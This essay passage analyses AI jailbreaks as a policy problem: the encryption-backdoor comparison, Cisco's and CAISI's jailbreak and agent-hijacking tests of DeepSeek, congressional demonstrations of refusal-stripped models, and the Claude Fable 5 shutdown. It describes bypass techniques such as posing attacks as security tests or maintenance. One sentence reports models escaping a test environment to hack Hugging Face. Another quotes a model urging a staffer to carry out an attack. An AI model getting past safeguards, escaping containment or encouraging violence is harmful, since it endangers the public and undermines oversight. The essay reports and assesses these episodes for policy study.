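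The question was not very good. Mathematics makes it practically impossible to read a well-encrypted message without the key, but a company can still keep a copy of the key. Parliament can regulate that choice, so Turnbull's answer is defensible as a statement about who makes the law. The rest of the exchange, in PM Transcripts' *Press Conference with the Attorney-General, Senator the Hon. George Brandis QC* (2017), is harder to defend. Asked how companies should provide access, Turnbull said that was "a matter for them". He denied wanting a back door, but he defined one as a flaw that the developer typically doesn't know about. When a journalist asked about a back door that a company built on purpose, which was exactly what the experts had warned about, he declined to speculate.

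A law the Australian parliament passed in December 2018 bars orders that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products, so parliament did include the experts' objection in the statute, as a limit on the power to issue orders.

Britain gave the objection less weight. Its Online Safety Bill let the communications regulator, Ofcom, order messaging services to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material. One candidate was client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the sender's phone before it is encrypted. WhatsApp, Signal and others warned that the bill could force them out of the country, Computer Weekly reported in *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill*. The government added a requirement that Ofcom obtain a report from a "skilled person" before issuing an order. According to Open Rights Group's *Disappointment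 as peers fail to protect privacy on encrypted chats*, Baroness Fox asked the minister to explain in writing why the experts were wrong. He answered that Ofcom would use the power on encrypted services only where this was "technically feasible".

On 6 September 2023 the minister, Lord Parkinson, repeated that condition in the House of Lords, and some newspapers reported a U-turn. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, disagreed, and SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that the power would stay in the bill. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), Lord Moylan objected that the condition did not appear in the clause. Parkinson replied that any technology had to meet minimum standards of accuracy and include privacy safeguards, and that Ofcom could not require one that did not exist. Moylan asked what would happen if a company said it had done its best and Ofcom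 did not believe it. He said Parliament would have left that decision to the regulator or a court.

The phrase "technically feasible" also left the experts' main objection unanswered. Engineers can build software that scans messages on a phone, but the dispute was over whether they could do so without weakening the privacy that encryption provides. The answer depends on how much loss of privacy the regulator accepts. Ministers could therefore say they had listened while keeping the power, and the companies could stay in Britain without having agreed to anything. The companies' threat to leave and the public campaign may explain the reassurance, but they did not get the clause removed.

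The dispute continued in 2025. In February Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to new customers in Britain, after press reports that the government had secretly ordered it to provide access. The US director of national intelligence announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand. By October newspapers were reporting a new order, limited to British users' data. US pressure seems to have influenced the British government more than any new technical argument, much as resistance from allies had once helped to change US policy.

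### How far the comparison with jailbreaks goes

In both disputes, officials ask for something that experts say nobody can deliver. The officials can't easily check that claim, and some of the people making it have products to sell. Critics of Washington's position on Fable 5 in 2026 were in effect repeating what cryptographers had said about police access to encrypted data.

But the reasons for the two claims differ. The claim about encryption follows from the system's design. If a key can open everyone's messages, someone may steal or misuse it however well it is protected, and an engineer can point this out before anybody builds the system. The claim about jailbreaks rests mostly on a record of defences that testers have broken, and nobody has shown that the next defence must fail as well.

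Comey's doubt about whether anyone had really tried is more useful with AI developers than it was with cryptographers, because the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that jailbreaks become much harder when developers put more money and effort into defences. An official who asks a developer what it has spent on defences, and why its rival's model is harder to break, may get a safer product.

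The claims also have different consequences for an official who believes them. If safe police access is impossible, a government can leave encryption alone, and messages stay as secure as they were, although some investigations will fail. If nobody can prevent every jailbreak, doing nothing leaves the model's weaknesses in place. An official could accept the engineers' claim and still decide that the model is too dangerous to sell. Developers who cite the encryption dispute as a warning against demanding the impossible would still need to explain why the model is safe enough to sell.

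The British wording would cause similar trouble in a law on AI. A duty to prevent jailbreaks "where technically feasible" would leave unclear how many harmless requests a developer may block and which attackers the safeguards must stop. A rule could instead require a model to withstand attacks by expert testers on a stated subject for a stated number of hours. Developers and critics might disagree about the right number, but both could test whether a model meets the requirement, as Blaze tested Clipper.

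## DeepSeek in 2025: how a test score entered politics

Testers who attack an AI model usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a bypass obtained the prohibited answer. In 2025, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had very high rates in two tests. A US cabinet secretary and a congressman used the later test to argue against relying on DeepSeek and other foreign AI.

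DeepSeek had drawn worldwide attention that January with R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, reportedly at a fraction of the usual training cost. On 29 January Meyer (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*, relayed researchers' warnings that people could trick the model into giving bomb instructions. Two days later Cisco published a test score for its safeguards.

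### Fifty successes in fifty trials

Researchers at Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, worked with the University of Pennsylvania to test R1 on 50 harmful requests. They drew the requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400. For each request, a program searched for a jailbreak that would get R1 to comply. The team used software to detect refusals and had people verify the jailbreaks. They found a jailbreak for every request, an attack success rate of 100 percent, and the test cost less than $50.

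Other models did better, some only slightly. Capacity, a trade publication, reported rates of 26 percent for OpenAI's o1 and 36 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gave 96 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. That is 48 requests out of 50, two fewer than R1. TechRadar also gave 86 percent for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. A commenter under Cisco's post attributed that figure to ChatGPT.

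Cisco had a commercial interest in an alarming result. It sells AI Defense, a product whose testing method resembles the one it used on R1, and it concluded that companies should buy "third-party guardrails". This is no reason to think its count was wrong. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised the model's safety, but the test could not show this because it compared finished models, not training methods. One reader offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety.

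### What the percentage measures

Fifty successes in 50 trials do not prove that an attacker would succeed every time. If the trials are independent, an attacker with a true success rate of about 94 percent on requests like these would still have a 5 percent chance of succeeding 50 times in a row, so the result is compatible with a rate that low at one-sided 95 percent confidence. At a true rate of 96 percent, which was Llama's score, the testers would get 50 out of 50 about one time in eight. Cisco's test is clear evidence that R1 is more vulnerable to these attacks than o1 and Claude, but not that it is more vulnerable than Llama.

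The calculation holds only for similar requests and the same kind of attack. HarmBench also counts each success equally, although its categories, according to SecurityWeek, include harms as different as copyright violations and chemical weapons.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models and judged the answers in several ways. One type of attack succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but only 2.7 percent when another AI model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers reviewed 50 answers from one of the models and found that 31 only restated the request. Cisco's human checks should have caught some such empty answers, but its published criterion was an "affirmative answer",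 not a useful one.

Testers could also publish very different rates of harmful answers for the same model depending on how many times they tried each request. Nguyen and colleagues put harmful requests to an older Llama model 100 times each, without any jailbreak. Even under the stricter judge, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests.

An attack success rate also doesn't measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what is already available. A complete and accurate answer counts as a success even if a search engine would have found the same text in a minute. A minister who hears "100 percent" could easily mistake how often the model complied for a measure of danger.

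Cisco's own researchers have since become more careful about the statistic. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) write that success rates from single prompts may not be enough to base safety decisions on.

Within two days, press coverage was leaving out details of the test. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had "bombarded" R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts and that it had "failed every single test". But the 50 prompts were the harmful requests, and Cisco's software had searched for a jailbreak for each one. Fortune's version suggests that R1 failed against a list of well-known jailbreaks, which would be a different and more embarrassing weakness.

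### The government's own test

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

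The testers sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94 percent of them, while the US reference models responded to 8 percent. (The match with the 94 percent calculated for Cisco's test is a coincidence.) NIST's announcement gave neither the number of requests nor the names of the US models, so readers can't calculate a margin of error, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap of 86 points.

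CAISI also tested agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which planted instructions divert an agent from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading US models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malicious software, all in a simulated environment. An official can't tell from this ratio how often agents were hijacked. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives one pair of the underlying figures. The original R1 tried to send out users' login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for US models.

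Ticong reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without any filters that DeepSeek may have put around its own app. That is the right test for a company that plans to download the model, but officials can learn less from it about the app on an employee's phone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as a national victory. He said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, but Lutnick's conclusion covered all foreign AI, including models from allied countries. His statement contained no figures.

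### From the score to a bill

Three days after the release, Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the evaluation could strengthen efforts in Congress to ban DeepSeek on government devices. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the evaluation would win more support from both parties for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act and for future bans on harmful AI from foreign adversaries. The bill predated the evaluation, which gave its supporters a new argument.

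Axios's list of findings gave the results on cost, hijacking and Chinese Communist Party narratives, but not the 94 percent figure. That selection suits the bill fairly well, because a jailbreak needs a user who wants prohibited help, and a criminal with that aim is unlikely to use a government phone. He could download the model at home, where the ban would not apply. Hijacking is more relevant because an agency that used a DeepSeek-based agent to read its email could be the victim. The most familiar argument for a device ban is that the app sends data to China, which neither an attack success rate nor a hijacking test measures.

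Eric Hartford, who has a stake in the matter because he develops "uncensored" AI models, called the evaluation a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objects that outsiders can't reproduce tests on private benchmarks. He also argues that warnings about national security blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app and running its model on one's own computer, where no data need leave the machine. He is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since gpt-oss is one. But Cisco's result for Llama supports his broader suspicion that the gap partly reflects how much developers spend on safeguards, and not only which country they work in. FAR.AI's tests in 2026, which found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, also suggest that a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how well its models resist jailbreaks.

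But Hartford concedes that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-tuned US ones. By then, two teams had reached that conclusion using different methods. A legislator who remembered only that DeepSeek's safeguards were much weaker than those of the best American models was right. Supporters of the simplified message can fairly say that including confidence intervals and grading rules would not have changed it. The message becomes a problem when someone uses it to support a claim the tests did not examine, such as that all foreign AI is dangerous or that a phone ban would stop misuse.

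The rivalry with China made such claims easier to accept. Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy, told Axios that the spread of Chinese models was "like Huawei on steroids". Huawei is the Chinese company whose telephone equipment Congress paid to remove from American networks, so the comparison implies a remedy. It also focuses on where a model comes from, which doesn't help an official choosing between two American models. The Government Accountability Office later addressed that gap with covert tests of US chatbots.

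### Official tests in 2026

Some of the 2025 findings were soon out of date. CAISI had reported that one US model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, the Chinese model was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder noted that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap, and suspected CAISI of a political agenda. But CAISI also reported DeepSeek's lower price, which is some evidence against such an agenda.

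In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* gave another Chinese open-weight model a "mixed" result on safeguards and security. The testers used 30 clearly malicious cyber requests and, for each model, the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, which an attack success rate alone leaves out, and found that jailbreaks often reduced it.

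GLM-5.2 did well on those 30 requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software without an openly malicious request. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. A headline based on the 30 requests alone would have made it look safe. Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether, as CAISI noted, so both GLM-5.2's good score and DeepSeek's bad one matter less for deliberate misuse.

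Two weeks later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of building software attacks, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading US models with their outer safeguards switched off. The US models could therefore do more damage, but Kimi K3's own safeguards did not block the work. An official can learn more from these two findings together than from either alone. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

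In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. Its foreword draws a comparison with Huawei, citing the $5 billion programme to replace Chinese network equipment. The chairmen acknowledge that the comparison is limited because companies can copy, adapt and rename a model, making it much harder to trace than a radio on a tower. They also write that someone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model for a few thousand dollars in computing. This is a better argument about misuse than a jailbreak score, but it applies equally to American open-weight models.

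In May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), the Commerce Department removed details of its agreements to test models from Google, xAI and Microsoft from its website. In June, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. CAISI still published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments in July. But on 8 November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

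Some results may be worth keeping secret, especially when they concern working cyberattacks. Legislators can still hear findings that the public can't, as the House committees did in classified briefings during their investigation. But Hartford could dispute the 2025 evaluation because CAISI had published it, and nobody outside the room can dispute a number given in a closed briefing.

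## Hearings and live demonstrations for the US Congress, 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress learned about bypassed AI safeguards through public hearings and closed demonstrations. Witnesses at the hearings described attacks and answered questions under oath. In the closed sessions, members typed questions into laptops and watched AI models explain how to commit crimes. The House Homeland Security Committee organised both, so the same fairly small group of legislators encountered the subject in both settings within six months.

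### A deceived model, explained under oath

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to the company that month, asking it to testify on 17 December. The hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, but members concentrated on the Anthropic report, according to *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

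Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous uses of its models, began by saying that nobody had compromised Claude's code or broken into Anthropic's labs, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's official record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said the hackers had used their own network infrastructure to get round the company's detection, and had then tricked Claude by presenting its tasks as ethical security tests. A human operator gave Claude the targets, and Claude scouted them in parallel and used third-party software to search for weaknesses.

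Graham was describing a jailbreak in the strict sense, and anyone who has heard of a confidence trick can follow his description. But "deceived" also makes the model sound like a blameless employee. A security firm's employee could call the client to confirm that it had ordered the test, while Claude had only the hackers' claim. Anthropic decides how much evidence of permission its model needs before it probes a stranger's network, and a legislator could reasonably ask about that decision.

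Graham estimated that the hackers had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work that people used to do. If so, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks, provided nothing else limited them. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and it implies that people still did part of the work, including choosing the targets. Politicians and reporters soon stopped mentioning the human role. Josh Brecheen, who chairs the oversight subcommittee, told the hearing that such campaigns now needed "little to no human interaction", and by April Politico was calling the episode a fully automated cyberattack.

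Members had written their opening statements before Graham spoke, and several used them to argue for positions that did not depend on Anthropic's report. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, criticised President Trump for letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government's cybersecurity agency had lost hundreds of employees. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, warned, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed," IAPP reported, but the warning did not include a particular remedy.

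Brecheen came nearest to the technical point when he said that even if American companies put safeguards on their models, attackers would find other ways to get the technology. He also admitted that many members "feel really unqualified" to discuss it.

### The closed session of 22 April

Four months later, members could try some of that other technology themselves at a closed-door session. The committee hosted the session with the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). NCITE showed members AI models that answered questions other models refuse.

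Press accounts were unclear about who presented the demonstration. Politico's article that day, which the House Homeland Security Committee republished as *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), credited "Department of Homeland Security researchers". According to NCITE (2026), two of the centre's academics, Sam Hunter and Joel Elson, led the session, and students worked through prompts with the members. A legislator who believed that DHS had presented the material might assume that the department had also assessed the threat.

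The accounts also differ on the audience. Politico described a briefing for all House members, while NCITE later said it was for the 33-member committee. The committee called the session bipartisan, but every member Politico or Axios quoted afterwards was a Republican.

The presenters distinguished "censored" models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, from "abliterated" ones, their term for models with refusals removed. The word combines "ablation" and "obliteration" and usually refers to editing a model's weights directly instead of training it further. NCITE also uses "uncensored" for intermediate models that refuse less often.

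NCITE gave reporters research in which users had asked a censored model and an altered one for a plan to attack the country's 250th anniversary celebrations in Washington that summer. The censored model refused, and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. During the session, members typed their own questions into American and foreign models whose names the organisers concealed. The subjects included a school shooting, a bombing of the Capitol and a nuclear weapon.

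Garbarino, the committee's chairman, told reporters afterwards that he had asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress. He said the answer took "under three seconds" and included suggestions about where to find the victim. He said this in April, so he was describing NCITE's session, not the demonstration Anthropic gave the committee in May. NCITE's account repeats the quotation and cites Politico's coverage, so Garbarino's recollection is the only evidence of how fast the model answered. The speed means little in any case, because a chatbot can write a refusal just as quickly.

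Other members were alarmed too. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that August Pfluger of Texas called what he had seen "very scary" and said Congress needed to work with industry to attach guardrails. Ogles was struck that most of the tools were available off the shelf, and said Congress was "light years behind".

### What the laptops could and could not show

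The demonstration that NCITE and Politico describe used models that had already lost their safeguards, so nobody had to trick them, although a sign at the session read "Demo Day: Jailbreaking AI in real-time". The one model in NCITE's comparison that still had its safeguards refused to help. Taken alone, that refusal is evidence that refusal training works against a plain request, but it doesn't show whether a jailbreak would have succeeded.

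Congress could sensibly demand Pfluger's guardrails of a company that runs its own model, but no safeguard at OpenAI or Anthropic can affect an altered model on somebody's laptop. Ogles's remark fits the demonstration better. In September NCITE (2026) put the number of abliterated models at more than 5,000, up from none in 2023, and noted that people can download them for free and use them without leaving records that the police could trace. The total probably includes many versions of the same few originals, so it is better evidence of how easy the alteration is than of how many different dangers exist.

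The April session also made the contrast between ordinary models and those that had lost their refusals look too sharp, because many ordinary models do not refuse reliably. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on a benchmark built by Tech Against Terrorism, reports nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models had lost their refusals, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. The other 25 still had whatever safeguards their developers had given them, yet only 57 percent of answers across all 27 models were full refusals. In another 15 percent, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. The testers used no jailbreaks, but when they changed the stated purpose from causing harm to research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent.

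No account of the session mentions a comparison with a web search, which would have been easy to add. Politicians advertise many of their public appearances, so Garbarino might have found much of the same information with a search engine. Members could have judged how much the model added if a third screen had shown the search results.

Tech Against Terrorism did make that comparison. For each request, its software ran equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, and the testers graded how much the AI model's answer added. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond an ordinary search. Fifteen of the 27 models produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that exceeded what was publicly available, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions. Each model answered about 90 requests on average,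 and one such answer was enough to place it among the 15. The organisation also graded its own test. Even so, these results are better evidence of danger than anything the members saw in April, and they support NCITE's concern.

The members also had no way to tell whether the plans would work. Gabe Evans of Colorado reported that the models had answered the question "How do I make a nuclear bomb?" A model can answer that question confidently without bringing anyone much closer to a bomb, since a builder would also need material that governments guard closely. *Guardrails Under Test* says that confident nonsense provides no uplift and warns that removing a model's refusals can make it perform worse. An expert in the room could have pointed out the errors in an answer, but explaining them in detail might have shown listeners how to correct the plan.

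Control Plane's *The DHS Introduces House Members to Jailbroken AI* (2026), a newsletter issue published the next day, argued that getting instructions was probably not the main obstacle for an organised group. Such a group could find them elsewhere and would still have to gather materials and build the device. Its author worried more about unstable people who would never have considered an attack without such easy help. *Guardrails Under Test* makes a similar argument about people who radicalise themselves. A model that gives no secret instructions may still correct someone's mistake, settle a doubt or encourage them over weeks of conversation.

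When NCITE returned to Capitol Hill on 1 September, a congressional staffer obtained a plan for an attack and then asked the model, "Should I do this?" The model answered, "Yes, you should." The exchange shows what a person wavering over an attack might read at that moment, though not whether the plan would work. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. Its count does not establish how many of those attackers would have failed or stopped without the AI.

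### The organisers' case

NCITE's defenders can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the session had a modest aim. Hunter said that some representatives had never seen such models and were surprised that they existed and were so easy to obtain. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who visited the seven laptop stations in September, had not known about abliterated models until then. Watching one free model answer a question that ChatGPT refuses is enough to show a member that such models exist, whatever the member concludes about the danger.

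Pedro Allende, the DHS under secretary for science and technology, argued that typing a question and seeing the answer was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson", unlike a briefing or a piece of paper. He has an interest in the success of a centre his department funds. But members had been hearing about the subject for months, and NCITE says the reaction in April led to the invitation to show the models to the whole Congress.

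Ogles also remembered the lesson. At a hearing six weeks after the April session, he asked about "jailbroken" models that anyone with a little technical knowledge could put on a laptop in seven to ten minutes. The ease of installing them was the most useful fact in the demonstration, but he also repeated its misleading term, "jailbroken."

HiddenLayer's *The Threat Congress Just Saw Isn’t New* argued that practitioners had known about such attacks for some time and that the session had mainly made them visible. HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so it gains from presenting the problem as familiar and manageable. But NCITE agrees with it on this point, since the session was meant to make a known problem visible to legislators. Experimenters have studied the separate question of whether seeing something vivid helps people judge it better.

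### What the companies showed

The day after the April session, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their new models for finding software flaws. Anthropic was withholding its model, Mythos Preview, from the public, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages to different groups of users. A committee aide told Axios that the briefings covered the consequences for critical infrastructure and a White House accusation that China was copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had held several such briefings for House and Senate committees that week, and one for the White House.

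Within two days, the members had watched freely available models with no refusals, and their staff had heard about far more capable models that the companies still controlled. Many experts worry that an open-weight model will become as good at hacking as Mythos and that someone will then remove its refusals. Members and staff could not learn from either meeting how soon that might happen. Garbarino told Axios that such meetings helped make sure that Congress was "asking the right questions", and it would have been good to ask the companies about this timing.

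In May the members also saw a demonstration from Anthropic, whose executives showed them Mythos finding software flaws and reasoning through them, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). A committee aide who attended concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the most advanced American models to find and repair flaws before enemies exploited them. Another person familiar with the briefing said members discussed chip exports, safeguards and the risk to water systems. Members also asked whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk, was affecting other agencies' use of AI.

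After NCITE's session, members talked about guardrails, and after Anthropic's, the aide talked about getting the model into more government offices. Both conclusions may be right, since they concern different models, but each is also one the presenter would welcome. NCITE receives government money to study terrorist uses of AI, and Anthropic had a dispute with part of the government over the use of its products. Neither presenter faced a critic arguing the other side, as witnesses at a hearing often do.

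### Four witnesses on 4 June

The House cybersecurity subcommittee heard four witnesses with rather different aims on 4 June 2026. Chris Meserole spoke for the Frontier Model Forum, a group that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support. Sandra Joyce runs Google's work on tracking hackers, Jack Cable heads a company that secures AI-written software, and Matthew Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for privacy and free expression. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides a transcript.

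Joyce was the most direct with the committee about the limits of defences. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, wrote that cybersecurity has never been a field "where absolute perfection is possible". She used the point to argue for faster detection and repair, which Google sells. She also pointed out that attackers don't have to wait for a model like Mythos. Google had found criminals using AI to help develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. Joyce told the hearing that they had no access to the models everyone was discussing and had built software around a less powerful one.

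Meserole argued that nobody should have been surprised. His written testimony listed earlier discoveries of unknown software flaws by AI agents: one in a widely used database in summer 2024, 15 found by Berkeley researchers in spring 2025 and about 20 found by Google that summer. The counts do not form a proper trend because different teams searched different software, but they show that AI agents could already find such flaws. He told the subcommittee that AI had caught policymakers unprepared three times in three or four years, with GPT, DeepSeek and Mythos, and that experts had expected each one. He recommended better channels between companies and government. However, the companies that support his organisation hold most of the relevant information, so they may be partly to blame for the surprise.

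Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, saw much of the danger in the government itself. He warned that agencies could use AI to sift Americans' communications on an enormous scale, and that secrecy would hide the mistakes. He also argued that agencies should stop keeping software flaws secret for spying. As AI makes flaws easier to find, an enemy is more likely to discover the same one independently, so it becomes less useful to keep a flaw secret and more useful to fix it. His statement contains the clearest explanation of AI agents in the record. It compares a language model to a brain in a jar and the agent software to a lab assistant who carries out the brain's commands.

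Members could challenge a witness's answer on the spot. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, said that the country was "crossing our fingers" that developers would warn defenders before releasing a dangerous model. Cable replied that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind and that adversaries could already use such capabilities. Magaziner was not persuaded, because large financial institutions had told him that Mythos had found thousands of flaws they had not known about. He thought the damage could have been enormous without the early warning. Both had a point, since a lead of a few months is short but long enough to repair some flaws. By Cable's figures, about 90 of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos had been repaired so far.

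The hearing went less well when Ogles asked about jailbroken models on laptops. Joyce answered about criminals who advertise "jailbreaked" bots on the dark web for as little as $99 a month, some of which are frauds. She then described how Google disrupts criminal networks. Such disruption can work against someone selling a subscription, but Ogles had asked about models that people download and keep, which have no seller to shut down. Nobody pointed out the difference, and the hearing moved on to antitrust law.

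### Looking for a law that followed

No public account links a bill or letter to these sessions. Pfluger had already acted on his concern about terrorists and AI before April. According to Control Plane, the committee passed his Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act in autumn 2025, and in March 2026 he asked the Government Accountability Office to examine how extremists could use AI. Anthropic's report prompted the November 2025 letter that led to a hearing.

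Two days before the June hearing, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government access to advanced models before their release. In Magaziner's view, Mythos scared some people in the administration into taking safety seriously. According to Politico Pro's *Washington’s Fight Over Advanced AI*, the review framework exempts open-weight systems. The main federal response that summer therefore did not cover the models that had frightened members in April.

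A different concern prompted a later bipartisan bill. According to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and, generally, models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Penalties would run up to $20 million a day. The bill would not apply to a person who removes the refusals from a downloaded model at home.

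The demonstrations may still have influenced legislators in ways that leave no record. Ogles saw what models without safeguards would answer, and six weeks later, in his opening statement on 4 June, he warned that a foreign adversary could copy an American model, strip out its safeguards and release it to the world.

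## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Five days after that hearing, on Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. By Friday night the company had switched it off for every customer, because the Commerce Department had put it under export controls over a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive had learned of the jailbreak from the company's researchers and told the Treasury Secretary. About half a dozen senior officials then argued about it with Anthropic's chief executive by phone. The government has not published its evidence. Reporters learned about the calls mostly from unnamed people on both sides, whose accounts conflict on several points.

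### How the news reached the Treasury Secretary

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic had said in April that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, could cause great damage if misused, so its case for releasing Fable 5 to everyone depended on the safeguards. Anthropic says it warned at the launch that people would find ways past some of the safeguards.

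Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government about the release several times beforehand and the government did not object. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a stronger claim from Anthropic, that the government had explicitly approved the release. An official who raises no objection has not necessarily approved the release, and the two sides may have left the same meetings with different ideas of who was responsible for it.

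Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found that they could get it to reveal security flaws in software by presenting the task as ordinary maintenance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. At this stage, Amazon's message concerned only one technique, some software flaws and, in one case, code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

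On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

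Politico reported a different account of how the conversation began. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, Cai and Haslett (2026) cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to a government request for feedback. Bessent might well take an answer to his own government's question more seriously than a remark at the end of another call. Amazon has declined to discuss it.

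The message changed over the next few days. On Friday an administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. But Amazon had tested Fable 5, the public version, and the message no longer included Jassy's worry about other developers' models. By Sunday, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that the workaround "opened the full cyber abilities" of Anthropic's more advanced model. Neither side has published anything that supports this last claim.

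Other companies may have added to the alarm. Axios reported that at least five besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and Fox Business reported that five others had also found the workaround. No public account describes what these companies told the government. A finding worse than Amazon's would make the government's reaction easier to understand, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

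### The calls and the letter of 12 June

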